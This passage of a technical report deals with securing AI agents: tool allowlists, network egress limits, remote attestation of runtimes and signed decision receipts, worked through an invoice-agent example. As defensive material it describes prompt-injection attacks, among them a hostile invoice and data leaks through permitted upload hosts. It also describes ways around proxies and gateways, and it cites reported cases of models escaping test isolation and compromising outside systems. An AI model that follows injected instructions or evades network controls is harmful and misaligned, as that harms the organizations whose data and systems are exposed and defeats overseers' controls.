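Runtimes are supposed to use a marketplace or a private registry rather than read the official registry directly. These intermediaries might copy new records from the official registry once an hour. The sample records in the documentation carry no publisher's signature, so a runtime has to rely on the copy being accurate.

### Lists that an organization manages

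The official registry does not accept servers on private networks, and its documentation tells companies to run private registries for those. A private registry can offer the same programming interface, so existing runtimes can read it. A company could list only the servers it has approved. To enforce that list, the runtime also needs a setting that refuses every other server, and neither the agent nor an employee in a hurry should be able to change it.

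Enclawed's software puts the restriction in the runtime, through the entries described above, while Microsoft's draft specification, *MCP Security Gateway*, puts it in a gateway. The draft specifies an identity check and a minimum trust score before access to tools, and a digest of each tool's description and schema that can reveal later changes. It also calls for checking the software that servers depend on against a database of known vulnerabilities.

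Only some of these controls involve cryptography:

| Control | Type of check | Who could defeat it without breaking any cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on a server's document | cryptographic | anyone who can add a key to the trust root |
| Levels that each key may vouch for | configuration | anyone who can restart the runtime with new settings |
| Closed list of tools for a server | configuration | anyone who can edit the server's entry |
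| Publisher's name in the registry | login or proof of domain control, at publication | anyone who steals the publisher's credentials |
| Digest of an MCPB file | cryptographic | anyone who can alter the record that supplies the digest |
| Private registry of approved servers | configuration | anyone who can edit the registry or point the runtime elsewhere |
| Gateway's digest of a tool definition | cryptographic | anyone who can replace the stored digest |
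| Gateway's minimum trust score | configuration | anyone who can lower the threshold |

Configuration can still provide strong protection. A closed list in ordinary code stops a misled model from sending mail as long as the model cannot edit the list. But configuration gives an auditor little assurance, because a company can show one file and run another, even if the file is signed.

### Who should sign?

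The publisher, the registry, an independent auditor and the operator could each sign something about the mail server, and they know different things.

The mail provider knows its own code and can sign each definition and build before release. These signatures are the best evidence of where the definitions and builds came from. But the provider has a commercial interest in calling its server safe, and it doesn't know which tools an invoice agent needs.

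A registry can confirm that a server's name belongs to a particular account or domain. Because this check requires no judgement about the server's code, a registry can do it for thousands of servers, but its signature would not be evidence that any of them is safe.

An independent auditor can read the code and has less reason than the provider to overstate its quality. The auditor's signature is most valuable when it covers a digest of the code examined. The document in Metere's system has no field for a digest, so an auditor who signed it would also be vouching for future versions they hadn't seen. The document also has room for only one signature, so a company that wants both the provider and the auditor to vouch for the code must collect a separate statement from each.

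The invoice company's security officer should sign the final allowlist, because the company operates the agent and only it can decide that the agent should draft replies but not send them. She can require other signatures before adding an entry, such as the provider's on the definition of `search_mail` and an auditor's on a report about the same digest. The trust root should then limit the provider's key to definitions and the auditor's to reports, so that neither can issue an allowlist. The officer's signature shows outsiders what the company claims to allow, but those who doubt the company will also want the auditor's signature.

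### What the May 2026 guidance asks for

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies ask organizations to restrict agents to an approved list of tools and versions, and to verify regularly that these are secure. A list of names alone, such as the one in Metere's system, does not meet that request. The agencies also want a trusted registry of third-party components, and they want organizations to check that each component is up to date and from a trusted source before adding it to an agent.

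They recommend least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, in the narrowest possible scope. A high-impact action should require credentials issued for that action, and the agent must not be able to change its own privileges. They warn that an outdated allowlist can leave an agent with access it should no longer have. They also warn against checking permissions only at startup, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. A central service should instead check identity and permission for every request.

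One of the guidance's scenarios is close to the invoice agent. An organization gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action appears under the agent's trusted identity. The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows why a company needs narrow credentials as well as an allowlist. If the invoice agent's mail password also permits sending, anyone who steals it can send mail without going through the runtime or its allowlist. The company should therefore ask the provider for a credential that only permits reading and drafting.

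The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also call for signed commands, and for agents to prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code. They don't specify a format for either or say who should verify that a tool is secure. Their most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk work that isn't sensitive. An agent that reads a company's mail and accounts probably wouldn't qualify, even if it can only draft replies.

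## How are permitted hosts specified and enforced?

Version 17 of the invoice agent's allowlist also permits downloads from `packages.example`. The security officer can pin a tool definition by recording its digest, but a host has no fixed text to hash. The machine that the name points to and the files on it can change without anyone editing the list.

### Why a host is hard to pin down

To reach `packages.example`, a program first asks the domain name system (DNS) for the site's numeric address. The site's owner can change the answer at any time, so a list of addresses goes out of date. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, publishes the addresses its cloud agents connect from. Its *Security & Network* says that Cursor changes these addresses from time to time and advises against using them as the main security control. Hosting companies also share machines among customers, so one address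 can serve thousands of unrelated sites, and permitting that address permits all of them.

A wildcard such as `*.packages.example` covers every name under the domain, including names that nobody has created yet. If the domain's owner lets customers create names under it, each customer can in effect add a host to the officer's list.

The same entry can also mean different things in different products. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, `*.example.com` covers `api.example.com` but not `example.com`, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. In Cursor, the pattern covers both, according to its *sandbox.json reference*. In Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, an entry without a wildcard also covers every subdomain. Signing an allowlist fixes its text but not which hosts it permits, so the signed text should also identify the matching rules.

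Products also differ in whether they can restrict access by URL path. Copilot's firewall accepts an entry like `https://packages.contoso.corp/project-1/` and permits only that part of the site, whereas Cursor's local sandbox matches only the domain or address.

Finally, a permitted site can answer a request with a redirect, which sends the program to another address for the file. CodeRabbit's documentation for its code-review tool notes that GitHub can redirect downloads of software releases to separate delivery domains, and advises against relying on one fixed hostname. Some legitimate downloads will fail if the runtime refuses all redirects to unlisted hosts, but following all of them lets the permitted site's owner decide which other hosts the agent contacts.

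### Four places to check a destination

A company can check a destination in the tool's arguments, when a program looks up a host name, when the program opens a connection to an address, or at a proxy, which is a program that makes connections for other programs.

| Place of the check | Information available | Information missing | Record it could sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's arguments | the full web address requested, the tool and the user | where the tool connects, and connections by other programs | the request, the decision and the reason |
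| Name resolution | the hostname and the addresses returned | direct connections to numeric addresses, and all paths and content | each name and its answer |
| Network address | the address and port of each connection | which site at that address, and all paths and content | addresses, ports, times and amounts of data |
| Proxy | the hostname requested, plus the path, method and content if the proxy decrypts traffic | traffic that takes another route | each request and the decision |

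Checking the arguments lets the runtime refuse a call before any traffic leaves. It works poorly for a tool that runs shell commands, because the command may be a script that assembles the web address only when it runs.

A DNS resolver that enforces the list of permitted hosts should refuse an unlisted name without forwarding the query. Otherwise, a program could put stolen data in the name, and whoever runs that domain's DNS would receive it. A program can also bypass the resolver by connecting directly to an IP address, but a firewall can block such connections.

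Coding agents often rely on a proxy. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an optional local sandbox that restricts shell commands and sends their traffic through a proxy. *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the proxy allows or blocks each connection based on the hostname the program supplies, without decrypting the traffic. It warns that code in the sandbox might use domain fronting, in which the visible hostname belongs to a permitted site but the encrypted request is for another site on the same service. A company can substitute a proxy that decrypts traffic, but that proxy can read every password and document that passes through it.

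A proxy also needs a firewall that lets the agent's machine connect only to the proxy. Otherwise, programs can ignore the proxy and connect to other hosts directly. OpenAI similarly advises companies worried about hostile DNS to add controls at a lower layer.

Each check can produce a signed record if the agent can't access the signing key. The record covers only traffic that passed that check, and an auditor who doesn't trust the company also needs evidence of which rules were loaded.

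### The URL gate in aiAuthZ

*aiAuthZ* describes a gateway that checks the arguments of tool calls and runs on a different machine from the agent. The agent has no credentials for that machine, so a misled model cannot read or edit the list of permitted web addresses. By default, the gateway only returns a verdict and the runtime makes the call, so the gateway doesn't observe the connection. A tool that follows a redirect can then end up at an address the gateway never checked.

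The main experiment gave 15 models eight attack scenarios, with five runs of each. An attack counted as attempted if the model made the dangerous call in any run. Among the 14 models that completed all the scenarios, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call from any model got through. But this result is weak evidence for the URL gate, because the simulated caller had a role that could not use those tools at all, so the gateway would have refused the calls whatever address they contained.

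Two smaller experiments are more relevant to data leaks. One placed an instruction to send data out in the middle of a harmless log and tested five models at four log lengths, from about 500 to 48,000 tokens. The models attempted the call in 12 of the 20 cases, and the gateway blocked all 12. The other experiment ran four dangerous calls, including a web request meant to leak data, through a live gateway, which blocked all four. The paper reports no test with a redirect or a changed DNS answer.

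In a banking test, the gateway used a strict list of known payees, which works much like a list of hosts. It blocked all seven calls that hostile text had induced, but it also blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee, which reduced the completion rate for ordinary tasks from 100% to 80%. A host list likewise blocks legitimate tasks that need an unlisted site. Neither of the two models had completed an attack without the gateway, so in this test the gateway only made them less useful.

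The paper also reports that when two runtimes kept their built-in shell, file and web tools, the model used those tools and bypassed the gateway. The software therefore includes both a program that checks for overlapping tools and a configuration that makes the gateway the agent's only route to the network. It can also keep passwords on the gateway, so tools that bypass the gateway don't have them.

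The gateway links its decisions in a chain of digests. It uses HMAC for users' messages and receipts, a method that creates and checks a tag with the same secret key. Because the gateway holds that key, its operator could have created any of the tags. The tags are useful to the company, but an auditor who distrusts the company cannot rely on them.

### A download from packages.example

Suppose the invoice agent tries to download a table of exchange rates from `https://packages.example/rates.zip`. The company uses an argument check, a proxy, and a firewall that blocks every route except the proxy.

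1. The argument check extracts the hostname and compares all of it with the list. Comparing only the beginning would also admit `packages.example.attacker.example`, which belongs to somebody else.
2. The proxy compares the hostname with the list again, looks it up and receives the address 203.0.113.20. It checks that this is a public address, because a private one could lead to the company's own machines.
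3. The proxy connects to that address, and the firewall permits the connection because it comes from the proxy. The download program checks that the server has a valid TLS certificate for `packages.example`.
4. The server replies with a redirect to `https://files.cdn.example/rates.zip`. The download program sends the proxy a new request, and the proxy refuses it because `files.cdn.example` is not on the list.

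Many download programs follow redirects automatically. If the company had relied only on the argument check, the agent would have fetched the file from the unlisted host, and the log would have recorded only `packages.example`.

Whoever controls a hostname can also evade an address check by returning a public address for the check and then a private one for the connection, an attack called DNS rebinding. Codex checks the addresses before it permits a hostname, but OpenAI says this only reduces the risk. To remove it, the proxy has to connect to the address it checked.

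To handle the redirect, the officer could find out who controls `files.cdn.example` and add that exact name to the permitted hosts, or the company could keep its own copy of the file. Either way, the correct host can still deliver an altered file, so the runtime should compare the file with an approved digest if she has one.

### What coding agents allow by default

Coding agents download a lot of software, and their makers have chosen quite different defaults.

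| Agent | Default access | Who can change it | Traffic outside the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex in the cloud | none | whoever configures the environment | setup scripts, which have full access |
| Codex on a user's machine | none for commands | the user, within an administrator's limits | web search, which by default uses OpenAI's stored index |
| Claude Code in the cloud | a long list of package sites, code hosts and cloud services | users for their own environments, administrators for shared ones | GitHub operations and connections to tool servers through Anthropic |
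| Claude Code's local sandbox, when enabled | no host until the user approves it | the user, unless an administrator locks the list | tools other than shell commands |
| Cursor in the cloud | any host | the user, unless an enterprise administrator locks the setting | Cursor's own services and code hosts, which stay reachable |
| Copilot in the cloud | a recommended list of package sources, plus GitHub's own hosts | repository administrators, unless the organization decides | tool servers and setup steps |

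The last column matters for attestation. If the invoice company ran its agent on Copilot's platform, it could sign a perfect list of hosts, but the firewall would not enforce that list on the agent's tool servers.

Turning on network access can also grant more than a user expects. When Codex runs on a user's machine, a separate setting sends traffic through its proxy, and without that setting, enabling network access gives commands unrestricted access to the internet. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a simpler choice in the cloud version, where users who enable access select an empty list, a preset list of common software sources, or every domain.

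Defaults also change between versions. Docker's *Policies* describes agent sandboxes that block all outbound web traffic unless a rule permits it. An earlier Docker page described a default that allowed internet access but blocked private addresses. An attestation that an agent uses "default settings" is therefore uninformative unless it gives the software version.

The list in force often combines several lists. Copilot combines the organization's entries with each repository's. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced in April that an organization can stop repositories from adding entries, but that each repository decides by default. Cursor's local sandbox combines a user's list with the repository's, unless a team administrator supplies a list that replaces both. An officer who signs only the organization's list could miss some of the hosts the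 agent may contact, so she should either lock the other sources or sign the combined list.

Locking the list of hosts may not be enough either. In Claude Code, an administrator can prevent developers from adding domains, but not from adding commands to the list of those that run outside the sandbox, where its network limits don't apply. In Claude Code in the cloud, administrators can't impose a single list of hosts on all of their organization's environments, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*.

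Two of these products can also continue without a restriction when something fails. If Claude Code's local sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, though an administrator can make the program stop instead. Codex can download an administrator's rules from OpenAI and store a signed copy. If there is no valid copy and the download fails, OpenAI's *Managed configuration* says that Codex continues without those rules. A company could therefore have a correct, signed policy that is not in force on some of its machines.

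OpenAI (2026) published an example of the settings it uses for its own staff, which permit `login.microsoftonline.com` and `*.openai.com` and block the text-sharing site `pastebin.com`. Codex must get approval for unfamiliar domains. An auditor would need the log of approvals as well as the list, because the agent may contact approved hosts that aren't on the list. OpenAI exports the proxy's decisions to permit or refuse traffic, which would supply part of that record.

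### Hosts that accept uploads

The officer listed `packages.example` so that the agent could download files. Suppose the site also lets anyone with an account publish a package. An attacker can open an account and send an invoice containing malicious instructions and the account's upload key. If the model follows the instructions and has a tool that can make the upload, it can publish the company's bank details as a new package, which the attacker then downloads. A check based on the hostname permits the upload because the hostname is on the list and the certificate is valid.

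Requiring a login doesn't stop an agent from sending data to an attacker through a permitted site, because the attacker supplies the login. A site is a risk if a stranger can receive data through it, however reputable the site is. Anthropic warns that permitting even `github.com` can create a way to send data out.

Cursor's cloud agents upload screenshots and videos to a storage area, called a bucket, on Amazon's servers. Cursor tells users to list that bucket's exact hostname rather than `*.s3.us-east-1.amazonaws.com`, because the wildcard would permit every bucket in the region, including one that an attacker has rented. The default list for Claude Code in the cloud includes `*.amazonaws.com`, which is broader still. Anthropic's proxy also filters content, but a company that copied the list into an ordinary firewall would have only the hostname rule.

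Codex in the cloud can restrict an agent to the web's methods for retrieving information (GET, HEAD and OPTIONS) and block POST, which sends data. This would block the attack in an example from OpenAI, where a command hidden in a bug report posts the latest commit message to an outside site. A program could still put data in the address of a GET request, which the site's owner can read in the server's logs.

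Claude Code's cloud version controls GitHub access more narrowly. A separate proxy accepts changes only to the session's working branch, and GitHub API requests can reach only repositories attached to the session. For the invoice agent, the company could host a read-only copy of the packages the agent needs. Otherwise, the officer's entry should include the permitted path and method as well as the hostname, and the company would need a proxy that decrypts traffic to enforce them.

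### Testing the limit

Two disclosures show why a company should test a network limit before relying on it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models compromised systems at three organizations during evaluations, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models got around their isolation from the internet during internal evaluations and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

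In the Anthropic evaluations, the instructions included a limit that the network did not enforce. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that the instructions described a simulated environment without internet access. Anthropic later reviewed 141,006 runs and found the incidents in six of them. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Reading a sample of logs is therefore a poor way to discover that an environment is connected. A single attempt to open a connection could have revealed it.

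The invoice company can make such attempts from inside the agent's environment, using test hosts that it controls:

- a permitted download, to confirm that the network works at all;
- a request to an unlisted hostname;
- a connection to an unlisted numeric address;
- a redirect from a permitted host to an unlisted one;
- a request to a permitted name that resolves to a private address.

The company should repeat these attempts through every route the agent has, including shell commands, web tools, tool servers and setup scripts. For each web request, it should also look for an entry in the proxy's log. A missing entry suggests that the request bypassed the proxy, even if it failed for another reason. The company can sign the results together with the date, the software version and a digest of the combined list. It needs to repeat the tests whenever any of these settings changes, because the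 earlier results would no longer apply if, for example, an engineer restarted the runtime with every host permitted.

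## How can an outsider verify which allowlist is in force?

The invoice company can test its network limits and sign the results, but an auditor who distrusts the company has little reason to believe them. The security officer's signature on version 17 proves to him that she issued that list, but the signature stays valid even if the runtime enforces a different one.

In remote attestation, the hardware signs evidence for the auditor with a key the company doesn't control. On its own, this evidence identifies the program but not the allowlist it loaded, so the program has to add a digest of the list. The auditor also has to know that the program enforces the list it reports.

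### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) runs a program in a part of the computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine. Other software, including the operating system, can't read or alter the program while it runs. An enclave is one such isolated area. Attesting a program in an enclave takes four steps:

1. The platform loads the program and computes a hash of exactly what it loaded. This hash is the measurement.
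2. The verifier chooses a random value and sends it to the program.
3. The program passes the random value to the platform, which signs it together with the measurement. Neither the program nor the machine's operator can read the signing key.
4. The verifier checks the signature with a public key from the hardware maker or cloud provider. It then compares the random value with the one it sent, and the measurement with the one it expected.

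If the auditor copies the expected measurement from the company's website, he learns only that the company runs the program it named. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a better procedure. The operator publishes the program's source code and build instructions, signs them together with the resulting measurement, and records all of it in a public log. The verifier reviews the source, builds the program himself and accepts the measurement only if his build produces the same one. This works only if the build is deterministic, meaning that the same source always produces the same bytes.

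The review is the weak point, because a measurement identifies code without showing whether it is good. Xie and colleagues planted ten violations of their security rules in a program and asked two commercial coding agents to find them. One agent found all ten and the other found eight.

### A binding for version 17

Suppose the invoice company moves its runtime into an enclave, where it has measurement M. The runtime loads version 17, checks the officer's signature and computes the digest L17 from the entries it will enforce. It also creates a key pair for incoming connections, and K is the digest of the public key. The auditor connects and sends a random value N. The runtime then computes:

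```
D = SHA-256(N ‖ L17 ‖ K)
```

The symbol ‖ means that one value follows directly after another. Each of the three values is 32 bytes long, so two different sets of values can't produce the same input. The platform signs M and D together.

The auditor chose N himself. He can compute L17 from his own copy of version 17, and K from the connection he is using. He computes D and checks that it matches the signed value, then compares M with the measurement from his own build. Each of the four values prevents a different deception:

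| Value left out | What the company could do |
|---|---|
| M | run a program that permits every host and reports L17 anyway |
| N | replay old evidence after switching lists, as long as the connection key stayed the same |
| L17 | run the approved program with version 16, or with a list that permits every host |
| K | get genuine evidence from the approved program on one machine while connecting the auditor to a different program on another |

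M also determines how the runtime interprets the list, because the measured code includes the rules for matching wildcards, which the officer's signature does not cover. The auditor should check in the source that the runtime computes L17 from the entries it enforces. If the digest were a separate setting, the company could enter L17 there and load a different list.

Even the full binding covers only the moment of the check. Suppose the auditor verifies everything at 10:00, and at 10:01 an engineer loads a list that permits every host. The program hasn't changed and the connection stays open, so M and K are the same. The evidence from 10:00 is still genuine, but the auditor would be wrong to rely on it. A second check at 11:00 wouldn't expose the change if the engineer restored version 17 at 10:59.

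Only the measured code can close this gap, since the company controls everything else. The runtime could load a list only at startup. A change would then require a restart, which would create a new K and break the auditor's connection. Alternatively, the runtime could count its list changes and include the count in D. In this example, the auditor would see the count rise by two between his checks.

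### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues built and evaluated Proof-of-Guardrail, a system for a related problem. A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs, tool calls or responses against safety rules. The system lets a developer prove that a remote agent runs a particular public guardrail without revealing the agent's prompts. It does this by measuring the guardrail but not the agent.

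The system uses Nitro Enclaves, the enclave service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). The developer builds an image containing a small Linux system, the guardrail and a startup script. AWS's platform measures the image when it loads. The script then isolates the network, starts the proxies and runs the developer's agent. In the experiments, this was the open-source agent OpenClaw with GPT-5.1 as its model. OpenClaw can reach the model only through a local proxy that applies the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and outputs. For each response, the platform signs the measurement and a hash of the user's input and the response. The user checks the measurement against the public code and the hash against the text of the conversation.

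Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering, and the user's check detected every attempt:

| Tampering | Evidence of it | Attempts detected |
|---|---|---|
| The developer changes a line of the guardrail | different measurement | 10 of 10 |
| Somebody changes a random byte of the evidence | invalid signature | 100 of 100 |
| Somebody changes the response | different hash | 100 of 100 |

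Any correct use of hashes and signatures would give these results, so the tests can find programming mistakes but don't measure how well the system would resist a skilled attacker. They also didn't cover replay attacks. In the demonstration on Telegram, a messaging service, the signed hash covers the response but not the user's question, so a developer could reuse an attested "No" from one conversation to answer a different question. Including the question in the hash would prevent this if no question were repeated, and including a random value from the user would prevent it in every case.

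Running inside the enclave made the system 25% to 38% slower, because of extra encryption and the network proxies:

| Task | Ordinary machine | Enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content check with Llama Guard 3 | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Response in the content test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Fact check with Loki | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Response in the factuality test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

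Creating the evidence took another 97.8 ms, and checking it took the user 5.1 ms. These delays are small for a chatbot. The percentages are rough, because response times varied widely (the 2,828 ms figure has a standard deviation of 1,663 ms) and the model ran on an outside service. The paper gives an average overhead of 34%, which matches the two content-test figures, but all four figures average 30%.

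The enclave ran on an AWS machine that cost $0.192 an hour, or about $140 a month. That is 18.5 times the price of a small machine that can run OpenClaw without an enclave, which costs $0.0104 an hour, or about $8 a month. Most of the difference comes from the size of the machine, since the enclave must hold the whole guardrail system in memory. A company that already runs its agent on a large machine would see a much smaller increase.

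### Why proof of execution is not proof of safety

Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise their system as proof of safety. A response could be harmful even if the user has flawless evidence that Llama Guard 3 checked it. In the researchers' tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. Loki caught 81% of the false statements.

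A hostile developer can make the problem worse by using the guardrail's code to search privately for text that gets past it. The code must be public so that users can compute its measurement. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that gets misleading advice past its guardrail and presents it with valid proofs. They suggest that users insist on guardrails that the research community has tested and recommends.

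The unmeasured agent is also a risk, because if it can execute commands inside the enclave, it may be able to disable or avoid the guardrail after the platform has taken the measurement. The paper's remedy is to let developers add only prompts and other text that can't run as code. The invoice company could likewise keep the agent's instructions private while making the program that enforces the allowlist public and measured.

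An allowlist is easier to attest than a guardrail because checking for an exact name doesn't require judging meaning. The evidence still wouldn't show whether the officer chose the right entries.

In the experiments, part of the guardrail also ran outside the enclave. The measured program sent text to Llama Guard 3 through OpenRouter, an outside service. The measurement shows that the program was written to make this request and act on the answer, but the user has to trust OpenRouter to run the right model.

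### Building the list into the program

The binding for version 17 keeps the list separate from the program, so the officer can revise the list without changing M. The company could instead make the list part of the measured program, as Xie and colleagues do in AEGIS, an attested API router.

An API router receives an agent's requests to language models and forwards them to one of several providers. An ordinary router decrypts everything it forwards, so its operator can read passwords in the agent's messages or alter a tool call in the model's reply. For example, the operator could replace a package name in an install command with a lookalike. A host allowlist wouldn't catch this, because the malicious package can come from the same permitted site.

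In AEGIS, the 851 lines of code that handle decrypted traffic run in a Nitro enclave, while billing, logins and the choice of provider account stay on the operator's ordinary machine. A small program on the user's computer checks the enclave's measurement, a fresh random value and the certificate for the connection, and sends nothing until all three are correct.

The list of permitted destinations has no separate digest because it is inside the measured program. The operator's machine can select a destination only by a short name, which the enclave looks up in that list. An unknown name gets no connection. To add a destination, the operator has to build a new program with a new measurement, and users have to review it before their software will accept it. This prevents the operator from silently reloading the list, but it would be cumbersome for a company that revises its list every week.

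Xie and colleagues tested four attacks by a router's operator:

- rewriting a tool call;
- substituting a package;
- rewriting only when a chosen trigger appears;
- collecting passwords from the traffic.

All four succeeded on an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS, which added about six milliseconds per request. The operator can still see when messages pass and how long they are. It also carries the encrypted packets and could send them to any machine, so AEGIS doesn't replace a firewall. However, the enclave releases readable text only to a server with a valid certificate for the permitted hostname.

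For the invoice agent, AEGIS could prove which model providers receive the company's data, but the agent's calls to the mail server and the ledger don't pass through the router. If the model itself generates a harmful tool call, AEGIS delivers it unchanged.

Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest attesting all of an agent's tools at startup, though they call the idea speculative and report no implementation. If the runtime keeps the same tools for the whole session, the initial measurement could cover every tool as well as the runtime and the model's weights. One piece of evidence would then show that the agent had exactly those tools. The measurement would not cover tools that the runtime loads later, and individually approved tools may have dangerous uses in combination.

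The proposal suits local tools best. For a remote tool such as `search_mail`, the measurement could include only the tool's definition and the code that sends the request, unless the mail provider also attested its own server. Similarly, a company that rents its model from a provider can't include the model's weights in the measurement.

Kurtz and Krawiecka also point out that attesting a program shows what it will do only if the program is deterministic, whereas a model chooses its actions as it runs. This limitation matters less for the allowlist, because ordinary deterministic code can enforce it whatever the model requests. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe one design that works this way, the Trusted Agent Platform by Bodea and colleagues. It runs several agents in one attested virtual machine and checks every tool call and network request against a policy there.

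### Proofs of individual calls

An outsider may care more about a particular result than about the agent's configuration. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) propose verifiable execution traces (VET), which attach proofs to an agent's outputs so that the user doesn't have to trust the machine that runs the agent.

Verification starts with an Agent Identity Document, which lists the agent's model and tools, the address of each service, and how to check a result from each service. The document's digest serves as the agent's identity, so changing the list of tools gives the agent a new identity.

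Most of the proofs come from a notary, an independent party that takes part in the encrypted connection between the agent and a service. The agent's machine and the notary each hold part of the information needed for the connection, so neither can complete it alone, but only the agent's machine can read the messages. At the end, the notary signs a commitment to the whole exchange. The agent's operator can then reveal enough of the exchange to prove to a user that a particular service gave a particular answer to a particular request, while hiding other parts, such as an account key.

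The service doesn't have to change anything, which is a practical advantage over asking every API provider to run an enclave. The cost is speed. Grigor and colleagues compared direct calls to five models with calls through a notary and calls through an attested proxy, which is simpler but can read the traffic. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the times were:

| Route | Time for a call |
|---|---|
| Direct | 1.80 s |
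| Attested proxy | 1.97 s |
| Notary, first message | 2.46 s |
| Notary, 32nd message | 6.61 s |

Calls through the notary get slower as a conversation grows, because each request to the model repeats the conversation so far. The typical slowdown is below a factor of three according to the abstract, but by the 32nd message it was above three for four of the five models and nearly eight for the fastest. In a demonstration, a trading agent used the proxy for public market prices and the notary for its private conversation with the model. A decision took 4.2 seconds when the agent used the proxy for both and 5.8 seconds with the notary, which is fast enough for an agent that trades occasionally.

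VET provides weaker evidence that an allowlist is in force. Each proof shows that a call to a listed service took place, but no collection of proofs can show an auditor that there were no calls to unlisted services, because the operator chooses which calls to prove. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that the operator can withhold results or reuse old proofs. They also assume that the notary and the remote services are honest, since an operator who colluded with the notary could invent an exchange.

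### Evidence that the operator signs

The gateway could also sign a short receipt whenever it permits or refuses a call. The Internet-Draft *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) proposes a format. A receipt gives the tool's name, the decision and the time, and it can include a digest of the policy in force. For the invoice agent, a receipt for `search_mail` could include L17. Anyone with the gateway's public key could check the receipt offline.

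In the August 2026 revision, Farley adds that the policy digest is an opaque label unless the issuer publishes how it computes the digest. An auditor who can't recompute L17 from the text of version 17 can tell that two receipts have the same label, but not which hosts the list permits.

As with signed tool definitions, the auditor must get the verification key from a source other than the receipt. Farley added a rule requiring this after a public test showed that an earlier version lacked one.

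The format doesn't require receipts to include a random value or sequence number. The April revision recommends rejecting receipts that are more than about 24 hours old, but the issuer sets the time, so it can backdate a receipt. Recording receipts in Sigstore's public log would show that they existed by a certain time. Each receipt can also include a digest of the previous one, as in Metere's log. This field is optional, so its absence isn't evidence that a receipt was deleted.

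These measures make it harder for others to tamper with the gateway's records, but a company that holds the gateway's signing key can still sign whatever it likes. If a receipt records that the agent ran in a sandbox, for example, only the company's signature supports that claim.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* has the same limitation. An organization that receives a request from another organization's agent also receives a signed report of the agent's model, tools and prompt, which it compares with an approved record. This would catch an employee who swaps the model on an otherwise uncompromised machine. But software on the calling machine produces the report, so an intruder who controls that machine can falsify it. In the paper's simulation, the comparison stopped every attempt to substitute a model, and none were stopped without it, but the tests didn't include falsified reports.

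*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) likewise relies on monitoring software controlled by a computing centre's administrators. The software helps the centre catch a hijacked agent, but it wouldn't convince someone who distrusts the centre.

The invoice company can make its receipts more convincing with remote attestation. The runtime would create the receipt key inside the enclave and include the key's digest in D, next to K. The auditor would then know that only the measured program can sign receipts. If the program puts the current list's digest and a running number in every receipt, a reloaded list appears as a different digest, and a deleted receipt leaves a gap in the numbers. Deleting the latest receipts leaves no gap, so the auditor should also get the current number from the runtime.

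### What the auditor still has to trust

| Approach | Signer of the evidence | What the outsider must trust | What can escape the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail (Jin and colleagues) | AWS's platform | AWS, the measured program and the services it calls | an agent that can run commands inside the enclave |
| Attested router (Xie and colleagues) | AWS's platform | AWS, the review of the code and the model provider | tool calls that don't go through the router |
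| VET with a notary (Grigor and colleagues) | the notary | the notary and the remote services | any call that the operator doesn't prove |
| Measured tool set (Kurtz and Krawiecka) | the hardware platform | the hardware maker, the reviewers of the tools and any remote servers | another agent outside the measured session |
| Receipts alone (Farley) | the gateway's operator | the operator | calls that bypass the gateway, and receipts that the operator deletes |

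The auditor relies on the hardware maker's signature instead of the company's word, so a compromised signature undermines every check that depends on it. Grigor and colleagues note that attackers have extracted keys from TEEs. Someone with a platform's signing key could produce evidence that passes verification for any measurement and any allowlist. Renting an enclave from a cloud provider keeps the machine out of the company's physical reach, but the auditor must then trust the provider to measure programs correctly.

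Bypassing the measured program is a more ordinary danger, because it doesn't require breaking any cryptography. For example, attesting the aiAuthZ gateway wouldn't have stopped the model from using the runtimes' built-in tools instead. The invoice company should therefore run the whole runtime inside the enclave, with only the network connection that the measured code controls.

The company could still run a second copy of the agent on an ordinary machine, with no allowlist, and connect the auditor only to the attested one. The attested agent's evidence would not reveal the second copy. To look for it, the auditor can ask the mail provider and the owner of `ledger.example` which credentials can access the company's accounts and when each was last used. If the attested runtime created its own credential inside the enclave and never releases it, activity under any other credential came from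 a person or program outside the attested boundary.

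## What can go wrong when every permitted tool is genuine?

Suppose the invoice company has done everything described so far. Its tools match their approved digests, the mail server passes the admission checks, and the auditor has fresh evidence that the runtime enforces version 17. These measures establish identity, but an attacker can still do serious harm with the approved tools, as an example with a single invoice shows.

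### A hostile invoice

Northfield, a packaging supplier, wants to know what its competitors charge. It sends an invoice with a line of small print asking whoever processes it to find recent packaging quotations and include them in the reply "for reconciliation". The agent then makes three calls:

1. It calls `search_mail` to find new invoices, and the model reads Northfield's text.
2. It calls `search_mail` again with the query "packaging quotation" and receives the competitors' prices.
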